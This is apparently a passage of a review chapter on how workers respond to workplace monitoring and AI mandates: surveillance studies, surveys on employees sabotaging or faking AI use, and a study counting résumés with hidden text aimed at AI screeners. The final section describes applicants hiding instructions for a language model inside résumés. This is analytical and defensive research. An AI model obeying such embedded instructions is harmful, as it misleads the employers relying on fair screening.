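In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by a person. They expected people to feel more constrained by AI, because people doubt that an algorithm can take their circumstances into account and so worry about behaving in ways it might misread. A student who took exams under automated supervision said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

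In the first of four experiments, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored them and one when a person had. They rated how much they had wanted to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or move to an organisation without it.

The second study put 157 students into groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. Some groups were monitored by a research assistant. Others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was actually a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, the monitor told every group it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions, and could comment on the study afterwards.

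One flaw was that the human monitor left the room and came back to deliver the message aloud, whereas the "AI" stayed throughout and sent text. In the third experiment, with 117 participants, both monitors stayed in the room as a name on a blank screen and sent text. In the fourth, 814 people imagined selling products by phone for a company that analysed some of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person analysed these calls, either to assess the participants or to give them feedback that would help them develop.

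| Experiment | Measure | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalled monitoring | Wish to resist (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 2. Group task on Zoom | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 2. Group task on Zoom | Ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 3. Same task, monitors matched | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 3. Same task, monitors matched | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
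| 4. Imagined job, for assessment | Intention to quit (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| 4. Imagined job, for feedback | Intention to quit (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.55 |

Schlund and Zitek call all of these responses resistance, but none of them is clearly sabotage. Open criticism is not adversarial use, and quitting is avoidance. They asked about gaming the system only in the first experiment, and they averaged those answers with answers about three milder wishes. Producing fewer ideas would be sabotage if people did it deliberately to make the monitoring fail, but there is little sign that they did.

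In the third experiment, people who felt less autonomous criticised the monitoring more, which fits reactance. But they did not produce fewer ideas, so loss of autonomy can't explain why output fell under AI monitoring. Stress may be a better explanation. One student in the second experiment wrote that the AI's message made the situation "more stressful and less creative".

The fourth experiment suggests that the purpose of monitoring matters more than who does it. People monitored by an algorithm were much less inclined to quit when it gave them feedback than when it assessed them, and with feedback they were no more inclined to quit than people monitored by a human. Even under assessment, the gap between algorithm and human was small and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Unlike feedback, a bad assessment could get someone fired, and people may have been reacting to that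 risk, whether or not they thought the company had a right to listen to their calls.

None of the four experiments had an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether monitoring provokes more resistance than no monitoring. They do suggest that an employer who replaces a supervisor with an algorithm should expect more complaints.

### The average effect on misconduct

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, is the best source for estimating the size of the link between monitoring and rule-breaking. Eleven of the samples, covering 2,815 people, measured counterproductive work behaviour. This is voluntary conduct that violates an organisation's norms, such as working less than agreed, wasting resources or humiliating colleagues.

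In theory, monitoring could deter misbehaviour, or employees could take it as a sign of distrust and retaliate against their employer. On average, monitored employees misbehaved slightly more. The correlation was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.16.

A correlation of 0.09 is small. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 54% of the monitored staff would be in the half of the workforce that breaks rules more often, compared with 46% of the others. Results also varied a lot between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.16. If those correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with *less* misconduct in nearly three out of ten settings.

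The estimate has other weaknesses. Employees or their coworkers reported the misconduct, and only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, so most of the evidence is correlational. Siegel and colleagues examined misconduct only after a reviewer suggested it. They also included Thiel's data, so their result doesn't independently confirm Thiel's. *Watched but not seen* (Jansen et al., 2025) lists increased counterproductive behaviour among the known harms of monitoring, but it cites both Thiel and Siegel, so someone who reads all three papers could easily count the same evidence three times.

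An earlier meta-analysis helps to explain why the average effect is so small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples and 17,512 people. Its comparison of monitored and unmonitored workers did not estimate counterproductive behaviour separately, but it did cover attitudes. Across ten samples, the correlation between monitoring and perceived fairness was −0.04 (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.09). If monitoring does not reliably make an employer seem unfair, there is no reason to expect resentment of it to cause a large rise in misconduct.

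Attitudes depended on the purpose of the monitoring. Workers felt worse about their jobs and employers when it was used to appraise performance or prevent losses (−0.20). The estimate was even lower for monitoring without a stated purpose (−0.27), but it came from only three samples and could be due to chance. When the purpose was administration or safety, attitudes were very slightly better than with no monitoring.

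Workers also had better attitudes when monitoring was less intrusive and more transparent, meaning that they knew more about what their employer collected and why. Ravid and colleagues regard monitoring thoughts, feelings or bodily states, for example by reading personal email, as the most intrusive. They rank tracking a person's body or location next, followed by measuring the work itself, such as typing speed.

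The meta-analyses don't establish that transparent monitoring also reduces misconduct. Siegel and colleagues had too few studies of misconduct to test whether the stated purpose of monitoring affected it. Kala and Lyons (2025) provide closer evidence in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, because they measured what workers produced. Digital surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but workers produced less when nobody explained why surveillance was present or why it had ended. A loss of freedom doesn't easily explain the drop after an unexplained ending, since the surveillance had stopped. Workers may have disliked not knowing their managers' intentions.

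### Monitoring that reduced misconduct

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found the opposite of what Thiel found. They hired workers through an online gig platform to enter information into website contact forms. The workers could earn bonuses by phoning the sites' owners, either to leave a scripted voicemail or to get answers to a market survey. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who skipped the work and who fraudulently claimed a bonus.

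Some workers first read a message about the employer's ethics code, some read one about its social and environmental commitments, and the rest read neither. Within each group, the researchers warned a random half that the employer might monitor their work. The warning alone reduced misconduct, even on the form-filling, where the threat was not very believable, though that result was less robust. Each message about values also reduced misconduct on its own, but hardly reduced it further among workers who also read the warning.

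The warning improved behaviour, but it also made workers feel less trusted, which damaged their relationship with the employer. Someone who believes in deterrence would expect both effects. An employer who looked only at attitudes would have judged the warning a failure.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants belonging to five chains that adopted theft-detection software. Waiters and bartenders can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and then deleting the sale, or by moving items between bills. The software searched sales records for six such tricks and sent managers a weekly report naming the people responsible. Its supplier installed it at one restaurant after another, in an order set by its own staff's schedule rather than by how much theft each restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still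 waiting for it.

Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and the reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Either staff were working harder or they had been stealing much more than the software could detect, and Pierce and colleagues argue for the first explanation. Staff earned tips, so those who could no longer steal had a reason to sell more drinks and serve customers better, and tips did rise slightly.

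Staff with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but most of the improvement came from people who stayed and changed their behaviour. Any resentment they felt did not outweigh the software's benefits to the restaurant. They could have switched to kinds of theft that the software missed, but revenue rose so much that widespread switching seems unlikely. The study did not measure whether staff thought the monitoring was legitimate, but they may well have, since few people would deny that a restaurant has the right to look for stolen cash.

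Call centres provide a third set of evidence. In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave (2014) first analysed 3,959 assessments of customer calls at one firm. Quality scores were 0.04 points lower for each extra day since an employee's last assessment. At that rate, employees assessed monthly would score 1.2 points lower than those assessed daily, about a fifth of the usual spread in scores.

Bhave then studied two other call centres, where 24 supervisors reported how much they used electronic monitoring on each employee and how often that employee took long breaks, surfed the internet or made private calls. Employees who were monitored more tended to do better work and be more willing to help beyond the job. Monitoring had almost no correlation with misconduct (−0.03).

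That finding is only weak evidence against a strong backlash. Bhave learned of misconduct only from supervisors, and employees who resent a supervisor's monitoring will presumably try to hide their misconduct from that supervisor. The call centres also monitored everyone, so the study compared more monitoring with less. Employees could see their own figures, and Ravid and colleagues associate that sort of openness with better attitudes.

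Supervisors may also watch an employee more closely because the employee is slacking. To account for this, Bhave predicted each supervisor's use of monitoring from four of the supervisor's own characteristics, including experience and general trust in people, and still found no link between monitoring and misconduct. But trusting supervisors may rate their employees more kindly, in which case the correction would introduce a new bias.

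Deterrence may work only on some people. Pierce and colleagues mention a field experiment at call centres in which Daniel Nagin and others found that a higher risk of an audit led some workers to invent fewer donations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* quotes one of Nagin's co-authors, the economist James Rebitzer, as saying that other employees don't cheat because they feel they owe their employer good behaviour, and that strict monitoring may erode that feeling. If so, monitoring would help an employer with many staff who weigh the risk of being caught, but could hurt one whose staff are mostly loyal.

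### When detection outweighs resentment

The decision rule from the previous section shows how both sets of findings could be right. In its invented example, a person who expected to gain 10 by cheating did so only when the system seemed illegitimate, because weaker moral reluctance then reduced the total deterrent from 15 to 9.

If the illegitimate system is monitoring that also raises the expected punishment from 5 to 12, the deterrents total 16 and the person stays honest after all. Monitoring that catches people can therefore reduce misconduct even while it destroys legitimacy.

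On this account, monitoring should backfire mainly when it can't detect the misconduct in question. The restaurant software was precisely targeted, since it identified the individuals who had used particular tricks. Burbano and Chiles found their more robust result where workers had reason to believe the threat. Many of the acts in Thiel's survey, such as damaging property or stealing office equipment, would not show up in a keystroke log. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can work when it leads to an immediate response to a specific offence, as when shop workers know they will be sacked if a camera records them stealing.

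The gig workers in Burbano and Chiles's experiment also behaved better on the form-filling, where monitoring was barely plausible. This doesn't fit the account so well, because a threat that few people believe should have reduced workers' goodwill toward the employer and deterred almost nobody. Perhaps even a small chance of losing pay was enough to deter people who had no existing relationship with the employer. A better test would use one group of long-standing employees and vary both how fairly the employer treats them and whether the monitoring can detect the cheating.

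The account also suggests that employers may misjudge whether their monitoring works. If monitoring deters the misconduct it records but provokes other kinds, its reports will show only the improvement. The restaurant study largely avoids this problem because total revenue would also have reflected hidden theft, but most employers who track mouse clicks have no comparable measure.

### Legitimacy among gig workers

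None of the experiments above measured whether people thought the operator had a right to monitor them. Surveys of gig workers, who are often managed through an app, come closer to measuring this. *Algorithmic control and gig workers* (2021) surveyed 621 Uber drivers in the United States about their autonomy, the fairness of the company's practices and their privacy, and treated the answers as a measure of legitimacy. It also asked whether they intended to keep driving for Uber and whether they used workarounds.

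The study distinguished between control over who may work, such as a check that compares a driver's live photograph with their profile picture, and control over how they work, such as passenger ratings and messages suggesting that drivers open doors for riders. Drivers' judgements of the company's legitimacy helped to explain how each kind of control was related to their plans to stay and their use of workarounds. Drivers who perceived more control over how they work tended to see the company as more legitimate, perhaps because some find the guidance useful or prefer clear standards to guesswork.

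This supports the second premise more directly than most of the experiments do, because it links legitimacy itself to attempts to get round a system. But it is unclear which causes which. A driver who already cheats may decide that the company deserves it, as Fame Razak may have done with recruiters.

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, reduced that problem by surveying 435 European crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. Those views in turn influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

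The loss of trust and fairness was greater among workers who thought the system judged their work out of context. This matches what Schlund and Zitek expected of algorithms, and suggests that letting workers appeal to someone who knows the circumstances might help. But the same belief weakened the link between surveillance and worries about privacy, possibly because a system with little information about a person's situation also seems less intrusive. Both findings concern what workers said they intended, and workers who intend to resist a platform may never find a way or may decide that the income matters more.

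### Evasion in practice

The clearest way workers subvert workplace monitoring is by feeding it fake activity. The blog Pluralistic (2022) describes a worker named Kraemer whose employer's software stopped counting her time as paid when she took her fingers off the keyboard to think or make notes on paper. She found that she could get her full pay only by doing "mindless busywork" that generated clicks, even when it interfered with her job.

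Kraemer was gaming the system, but for money she felt she had already earned. Her case shows why gain and legitimacy are difficult to separate as motives at work. An unfair measure gives people both a grievance and a financial reason to cheat, and correcting it would remove both. An employer who saw only a rise in pointless clicks could not tell which motive mattered more.

Some people game a measure without deceiving anybody. Pluralistic mentions an engineering worker whose boss judged her by how many trouble tickets she closed, and who became "a ticket-closing machine". She did what her boss had asked for, but the number of tickets she closed was a poor measure of the quality of her work.

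Other employees use devices that move the mouse or programs that press keys, and some employers have dismissed people for faking activity this way. The dismissals show that faking happens, but not that resentment motivates it. Someone who runs a mouse jiggler may want to sleep late, may have finished the day's work by noon, or may object to the monitoring software on principle. The dismissals are also a poor guide to how common faking is, because they cover only people who were caught.

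Gig workers have more opportunities for evasion because no supervisor is physically present. *Algorithmic control and gig workers* summarises earlier research in which drivers switched off their GPS, moved to a rival app, or cancelled rides to avoid bad ratings. Drivers have also acted together, logging off at the same time so that the app would register a shortage of cars and raise fares. This takes more organisation than acting alone, but the prospect of higher fares would explain it even if every driver considered the company legitimate. Resentment may have more influence on whether drivers trust one another enough to join in.

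Evasion can also lead to more monitoring. *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* describes how workers' attempts to avoid being watched help managers justify watching them. Such a cycle would be another reason for caution about the correlation that Siegel and colleagues found, since some of it may come from employers increasing monitoring in response to misconduct.

The cycle is not inevitable. *Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* describes drivers who came to accept their employer's monitoring because outsiders were filming them too, probably because the employer's recording can protect a driver when a stranger's video shows only part of an incident. The monitoring was no less intrusive, but it was now useful to the drivers. Their acceptance may therefore owe as much to self-interest as to any belief in the employer's right to watch them, and it could disappear if the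 employer began using the recordings mainly to punish them.

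## Employees told to use AI

Employees told to use an AI tool write the prompts, check the answers and decide what to do with them, so an unwilling employee has many chances to make the tool fail. In a survey by Writer and Workplace Intelligence, 29% of employees admitted to sabotage, including 44% of those in Generation Z (born from about 1997). The survey defined sabotage so loosely that many of these employees probably liked AI, but news reports often suggest, usually citing this survey, that a large minority of employees make AI tools fail on purpose.

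### Who answered and who paid

Writer (2026) surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. It included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so the 29% describes only AI users. This leaves out people who refuse to use AI, who may have stronger objections of principle. According to Gallup data in Jones (2026), *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security.

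Writer sells software for building and supervising AI agents. Its *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) warns about employees who use unapproved tools, argues that IT departments need central control, and presents Writer's own product as the answer. Writer benefits when executives think of using unapproved tools as sabotage. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* quotes a Writer vice president who praises the research firm for earning attention and "driving lead velocity", which roughly means finding potential customers faster. Writer's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the label "sabotage", though it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

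The survey is also poor evidence of a trend. Its first edition, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), found that 31% of 800 American employees were saboteurs. With samples of this size, the two-point difference between the editions could easily be due to chance, and the second edition covered more countries. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* reports a rise among Generation Z from 41% to 44%. But the text of the 2025 report gives 41% for Generation Z and Millennials together, while a caption gives it for Generation Z alone.

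### Sabotage or enthusiasm

The 2025 report is the more useful of the two for working out what people did, because it gives figures for separate acts.

| What employees said they did | Share in 2025 | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Entered company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Usually a workaround |
| Used AI tools that their employer doesn't permit | 20% | Workaround |
| Knew of an AI security leak and didn't report it | 16% | Unclear |
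| Tampered with performance metrics to make AI look bad | "1 out of 10" | Sabotage |
| Deliberately produced low-quality output | "1 out of 10" | Usually sabotage |
| Refused to use AI tools or their output | "1 out of 10" | Avoidance |
| Refused AI training | "1 out of 10" | Avoidance |

Writer listed the two kinds of sabotage and the two kinds of refusal in one sentence about "1 out of 10 workers". Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* took this to mean one in ten for all four acts combined. If so, at most 10% of employees, or about 80 of the 800, tried to make AI fail. If Writer meant one in ten for each act, the share is between 10% (if the same people committed both kinds of sabotage) and 20% (if nobody committed both). Either way, the share is far below 31%.

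Even the poor work may not always have been sabotage. Angelo described the 2026 version as work meant to make AI look ineffective, but Futurism described it as using low-quality AI output without fixing it. A busy or lazy employee might do that without wanting to discredit AI.

The most common act on the list, entering company information into an unapproved tool, is particularly weak evidence of hostility to AI. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports a survey of 6,500 people in seven countries in which 43% of AI users said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Most of the users had received no training in the security or privacy risks. In an Australian survey by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 86% of employees who were expected to use AI also used personal AI tools, to work more efficiently or do more complex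 tasks. Most of them had company tools too.

Journalists used to report employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" as good news. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, recalls that it once looked like enthusiasm, when an MIT study found employees at more than 90% of companies using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks.

In Writer's 2025 survey, 90% of employees were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI. Writer also counted 31% as "saboteurs" who worked against their company's AI strategy. Since at most 10% of employees were not optimistic, at least two-thirds of the saboteurs must have been. More than a third of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted.

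In its 2026 figures, Writer reported that 35% of employees had put proprietary information into public AI tools, which it listed as an example of sabotage, yet it counted only 29% as saboteurs. The headline 29% therefore can't include everyone who did one of the listed acts. Some respondents may reasonably not have seen pasting in company data as working against their employer.

Employees who use unapproved AI may love the technology and still think the IT department has no right to ban the best chatbot. They are defying a restriction on AI, so a campaign to make staff more enthusiastic about it would probably make the problem worse. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* quotes Oliver Simonnet, a security researcher, who says people look for alternatives when governance becomes "a blocker rather than an enabler". Whatever the motive, any data leaked through unapproved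 use could do real damage.

### Reasons for working against the strategy

Writer asked the employees who admitted to sabotage why they did it, and let them give more than one reason. The table shows all eight reasons from 2025 and the five figures that Angelo and ITPro reported for 2026.

| Reason | 2025 | 2026 | Is it a complaint about legitimacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diminishes my value or creativity | 33% | 26% | Possibly, if the employee feels disrespected |
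| I don't want AI to take over my job | 28% | 30% | Not by itself |
| AI has too many security issues | 28% | 28% | Not by itself |
| My company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | – | No |
| AI adds to my workload | 24% | 20% | Possibly, if the extra work seems unfair |
| My company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% | Possibly, if the complaint is about fairness |
| AI is inherently biased and unethical | 20% | – | Yes, though not about the employer in particular |
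| I don't like change | 17% | – | No |

The percentages cover only people who admitted to sabotage. In 2026 there were about 350 of them, so the 30% who feared for their jobs were roughly 100 people out of 1,200.

An employee can fear losing a job to AI while accepting that the employer has the right to automate it. Sabotage would then be a way to protect an income, and the employee might sabotage even a fair rollout. Fear can also come with a sense of injustice, for instance if executives promised that AI would only assist staff and then used it to replace them. The survey can't show whether the 100 people felt only fear or also a sense of injustice.

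"Poorly executed" is just as vague, since it could mean that managers ignored objections or that the software kept crashing. Security is a strange reason to give, because many of the acts Writer counted put company data at risk.

The largest gap in Writer's list of eight reasons is that it doesn't include the employer failing to ask or explain, or having no right to impose the tool. Someone who resented not being consulted would have had to pick another reason, perhaps "poorly executed". Writer nevertheless advised companies to include employees in planning and to be open about what AI is for. The advice may be sensible, but the survey didn't test whether excluding employees leads to sabotage.

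### How common resistance is

Other surveys find both widespread resistance and widespread enthusiasm, partly because "resistance" can mean anything from disliking a tool to sabotaging it. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,986 employees in July 2025 and found that 65% were excited to use AI at work. Gartner rejected executives' common claim that resistance was to blame for poor returns on AI, and put more of the blame on executives who rushed its introduction. It also reported that 37% of employees didn't use AI, even though they could, because their co-workers weren't using it.

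By the autumn of 2026, Gartner's message had changed. *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries. Of those expected to use AI, 47% were resisting it, mainly because they feared losing their jobs. Among the consequences, Blake mentions people who quietly don't use the tools or find workarounds. Most of this is avoidance, so it would be a mistake to count the 47% as saboteurs.

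In November 2026 Gartner named "AI sabotage" as a business risk, forecasting that by 2028 companies would fail to recover about half of their AI budgets because of it. A Korean news article, *“일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (Lee, 2026), summarises the three types Gartner described. Some employees pretend to go along with AI, act as if they are bad at it, and keep working as before. Others use unapproved tools. A third group distorts prompts or leaves out necessary data so that the AI produces worse results. Only this last type is clearly sabotage, and Lee doesn't say how common it is.

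Pretending to be bad at AI resembles the feigned ignorance that Scott saw among poor villagers in Malaysia. Aram Arslanian, a consultant quoted in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026), describes the same tactic in offices. Employees appear to comply and accept feedback but make the change so tedious for their managers that the managers eventually leave them alone. Surveys probably undercount this tactic because it works only if it looks like incompetence.

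Counting how often people skip AI can also overstate resistance. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. More than 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. But the 54% would include an employee who uses AI every day and once wrote an email without it because that was quicker.

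The evidence from the health-services company TELUS Health is even thinner. Jamie MacLennan, one of its executives, told a conference in September 2026 that the company's research was finding "a significant number" of staff sabotaging AI strategies, but Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) gives no figure. MacLennan blamed employers who tell staff, especially younger ones, that AI will take their jobs.

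BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm, is evidence against a general revolt. It found that 74% of office workers without management duties used AI at least several times a week, up from 51% a year earlier. Of the regular users in this group, 57% said they enjoyed their work more since adopting it. Employers may have required some of the use, but not the reports of enjoyment.

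BCG also found that only 33% of these office workers thought their leaders communicated clearly about AI. Poor communication alone doesn't seem to turn most people against AI, since so many of these workers enjoy it. It may still turn a minority against AI, and BCG didn't ask about sabotage.

### Faking AI use

Some employees respond to pressure to use AI by pretending to use it. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by Software Finder, 13% said they had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that half of the workers described themselves as resisting new AI tools and that 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable.

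Employees who fake their use of an AI tool keep their employer from finding out whether staff use it, but they don't damage the tool itself. If managers track logins or prompts, an employee who opens the tool and ignores it will inflate the figures, much as Kraemer generated clicks so that monitoring software would count her time as paid. The employer may then renew an expensive contract for a tool that hardly anyone finds useful.

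Employees have a strong motive to fake use even if they feel no resentment. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off people who wouldn't or couldn't use AI, and 77% said that those who refused to become proficient would not get promotions. According to EMARKETER, only 27% of employees thought they could lose their jobs for refusing, so many underestimate the danger. They also seem unlikely to get caught, since only 6% of Software Finder's respondents thought managers knew accurately how often staff used the tools.

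Under the decision rule described earlier, punishing refusal raises the benefit of faking compliance without making it much riskier. A mandate may therefore turn honest avoidance into deception, which is harder for an employer to notice and correct. Employees who think the mandate is unfair may have fewer qualms about faking, but the incentive to fake doesn't depend on the mandate's legitimacy.

Software Finder asked one question that comes close to legitimacy, and only 16% of workers believed their company was adopting AI for genuine business value rather than because of hype or competitive pressure. A simple first test would be to compare how often believers and doubters faked AI use, but Lichtenberg's article doesn't do this. It reports that resisters earned about 20% less than people who embraced AI, probably because managers and other well-paid staff are more likely to adopt it. A fair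 comparison would therefore need to allow for pay and seniority.

Other pretences have little to do with resistance. The software company WalkMe surveyed 2,037 American workers for its 2026 report, and 28.3% admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*). Smith cites a Canadian survey by the bank TD in which nearly one in three workers admitted to exaggerating their AI skills. These people were trying to look keen. WalkMe's figure also fell while more Americans were growing angry about AI, so anger is unlikely to explain this kind of pretence.

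### Training a replacement

Employees who teach an AI system how they do their jobs have more to fear than those who only use one. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* notes that some workers think using AI at all could train it to take over their duties. Dan Adika, the chief executive of WalkMe, told Lichtenberg that companies are asking staff to add their expertise to a "company brain", a shared memory that AI agents can use. He said that helping to build it is "putting a sword on your neck", because a team of ten might then shrink to three.

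An employee in that position could leave out important details, explain a task badly or enter false information. Self-interest gives an employee limited reason to do this alone. If the other nine members of a ten-person team teach the system properly, one person's silence will hardly delay it, and managers may well pick the uncooperative person for dismissal. Spoiling the data protects jobs mainly when many people do it, or when one person knows something nobody else does.

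An employee who spoils training data alone, when colleagues could easily supply the same knowledge, has little to gain and may be acting out of resentment. A whole team that agrees to withhold its knowledge could be acting rationally to protect everyone's income. Managers who discover bad data should therefore find out who else had the same knowledge before judging motives.

### Fear of job loss and lack of a say

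Employees may sabotage AI tools because they fear being replaced or because they resent not being consulted. If fear is the main cause, a credible promise of no layoffs should reduce sabotage even if management chose the tool without asking anyone. If resentment is the main cause, giving employees a real say should reduce sabotage even among those who may still lose their jobs. None of the surveys from Writer, Gartner, BCG, Software Finder or WalkMe separates the two causes.

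Lee describes two Korean surveys of workers' responses to AI. In one, of 169 union members at the national health insurer's call centre, 78.1% tended to refuse when their employer asked them to use AI, and 88.8% thought AI would eliminate their jobs. In the other, of 1,078 people in the games industry, 77.3% felt that AI made their jobs less secure, and only 26.7% reported formal talks about it between management and labour. Yet 80.3% said AI had made their work more efficient.

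Fear was high in both groups, including the one where most people found AI useful. The call-centre workers may refuse more openly because a union protects them, which would fit Scott's view that people resist in secret when they can't safely object. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a sample of union members probably includes more critics of management than the workforce as a whole.

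Workers' fear for their jobs may also reflect a grievance about pay. Lichtenberg's article links sabotage to research by the asset manager Apollo, which estimated that real wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points after 2023, relative to less exposed ones. The research found no significant change in employment, and it didn't measure sabotage. Greenberg's factories, where theft rose after a pay cut, are a similar case, except that those workers knew exactly how much pay they had lost and when. Few office workers could tell that AI had cost them a raise.

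An experiment could separate the two motives by hiring people for several weeks to write examples that train an AI system. The researcher would tell half of them, chosen at random, that the system will take over their task when the contract ends, and tell the others that they will keep the work. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would help choose which examples the system learns from, while the rest would receive the same rules from a manager. Everyone would earn a fixed wage, and some tasks would have known correct answers so that the researcher could measure errors.

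More errors among those facing replacement would suggest fear, or weaker motivation in people whose work is about to end. To tell sabotage from slacking, the researcher could give everyone some tasks that won't train the system. Careless workers would do badly on both kinds of task, but saboteurs would do worse on the ones that train their replacement. If having a say reduced that gap in performance even among people about to lose the work, resentment would be the better explanation. The researcher would need to make sure that people who chose their own examples didn't choose easier ones.

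Losing a few weeks of paid tasks is a much smaller threat than losing a career, so such an experiment would probably understate fear. It could understate resentment too, because temporary workers may not expect anyone to consult them.

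## Automated hiring and manipulated applications

Employees can complain to a manager about an AI tool, but job applicants are usually outsiders who can't see how a company's AI screener works. Some hide text in their résumés to improve their ranking. The text stays in the file, so researchers can count how many applicants do this without relying on what people admit in surveys. The counts are far lower than the best-known survey figure, and most of the evidence suggests that applicants do it mainly for personal gain.

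### How software reads a résumé

Résumé screening software usually begins by extracting the text from the file, including any words too faint or too small for a recruiter to see. It typically sorts the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and may search these for keywords that match the job's requirements. A language model may then score or rank the candidates.

Hidden text can therefore make a candidate seem a better match for the job by adding skills or experience. It can also contain instructions for the language model, which receives the résumé together with the employer's instructions and may fail to tell the two apart.

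Applicants have good reason to worry about missing keywords. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates lose out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly. An applicant who adds hidden text listing skills they really have may feel they are only correcting the employer's mistake.

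### One résumé in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. One set contained 83,277 résumés from a candidate-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other contained 113,405 résumés from several companies' applicant databases, covering July 2019 to December 2025. Their detector first looked for text that a reader could hardly see. A language model then classified that text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second.

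The checks by Zhang and colleagues don't quite support their claim that this is a lower bound, because the true share could be slightly below 1% or well above it. After reviewing samples by hand, they estimated that 86% of flagged résumés contained manipulation. The rest had harmless features such as watermarks or decorative text. At that rate, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were manipulated, or 0.9% of the total. The researchers also reviewed 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out that the detectors missed hidden text in as many as 3% of résumés.

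More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only skills, experience or similar content, with no command to the AI. Commands appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the first set and 4.3% in the second, or roughly 140 résumés in total, about one in 1,400 of all those examined. Tom Oliver's trick of addressing the chatbot directly is therefore rare, though it gets most of the press attention.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but their results show a rise and then a fall. In the company databases, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

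*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of manipulated résumés in the matching product still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If their share fell by a third over the same period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, so the rise came from hireEZ handling more résumés rather than from applicants becoming more willing to cheat.

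In the Rutgers surveys, Americans grew angrier about AI between late 2024 and August 2026, yet the share of résumés with hidden text fell for much of that time. This counts against resentment as the main cause of the hidden text. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. A greater risk of getting caught could have masked the effect of growing anger.

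Engineering and information technology accounted for the most flagged résumés, mainly because many applicants worked in those fields. Their rates were close to average or slightly above, while marketing and project management had higher rates in both sets. People with entry-level or executive job titles hid text more often than average, and managers did so least often. Master's graduates hid text slightly more often than people with bachelor's degrees (1.26% versus 1.07% in the first set), as did applicants in Asia and Europe compared with those in North America. People with PhDs had the lowest rate, at about 0.6%, but only 12 of their résumés were flagged.

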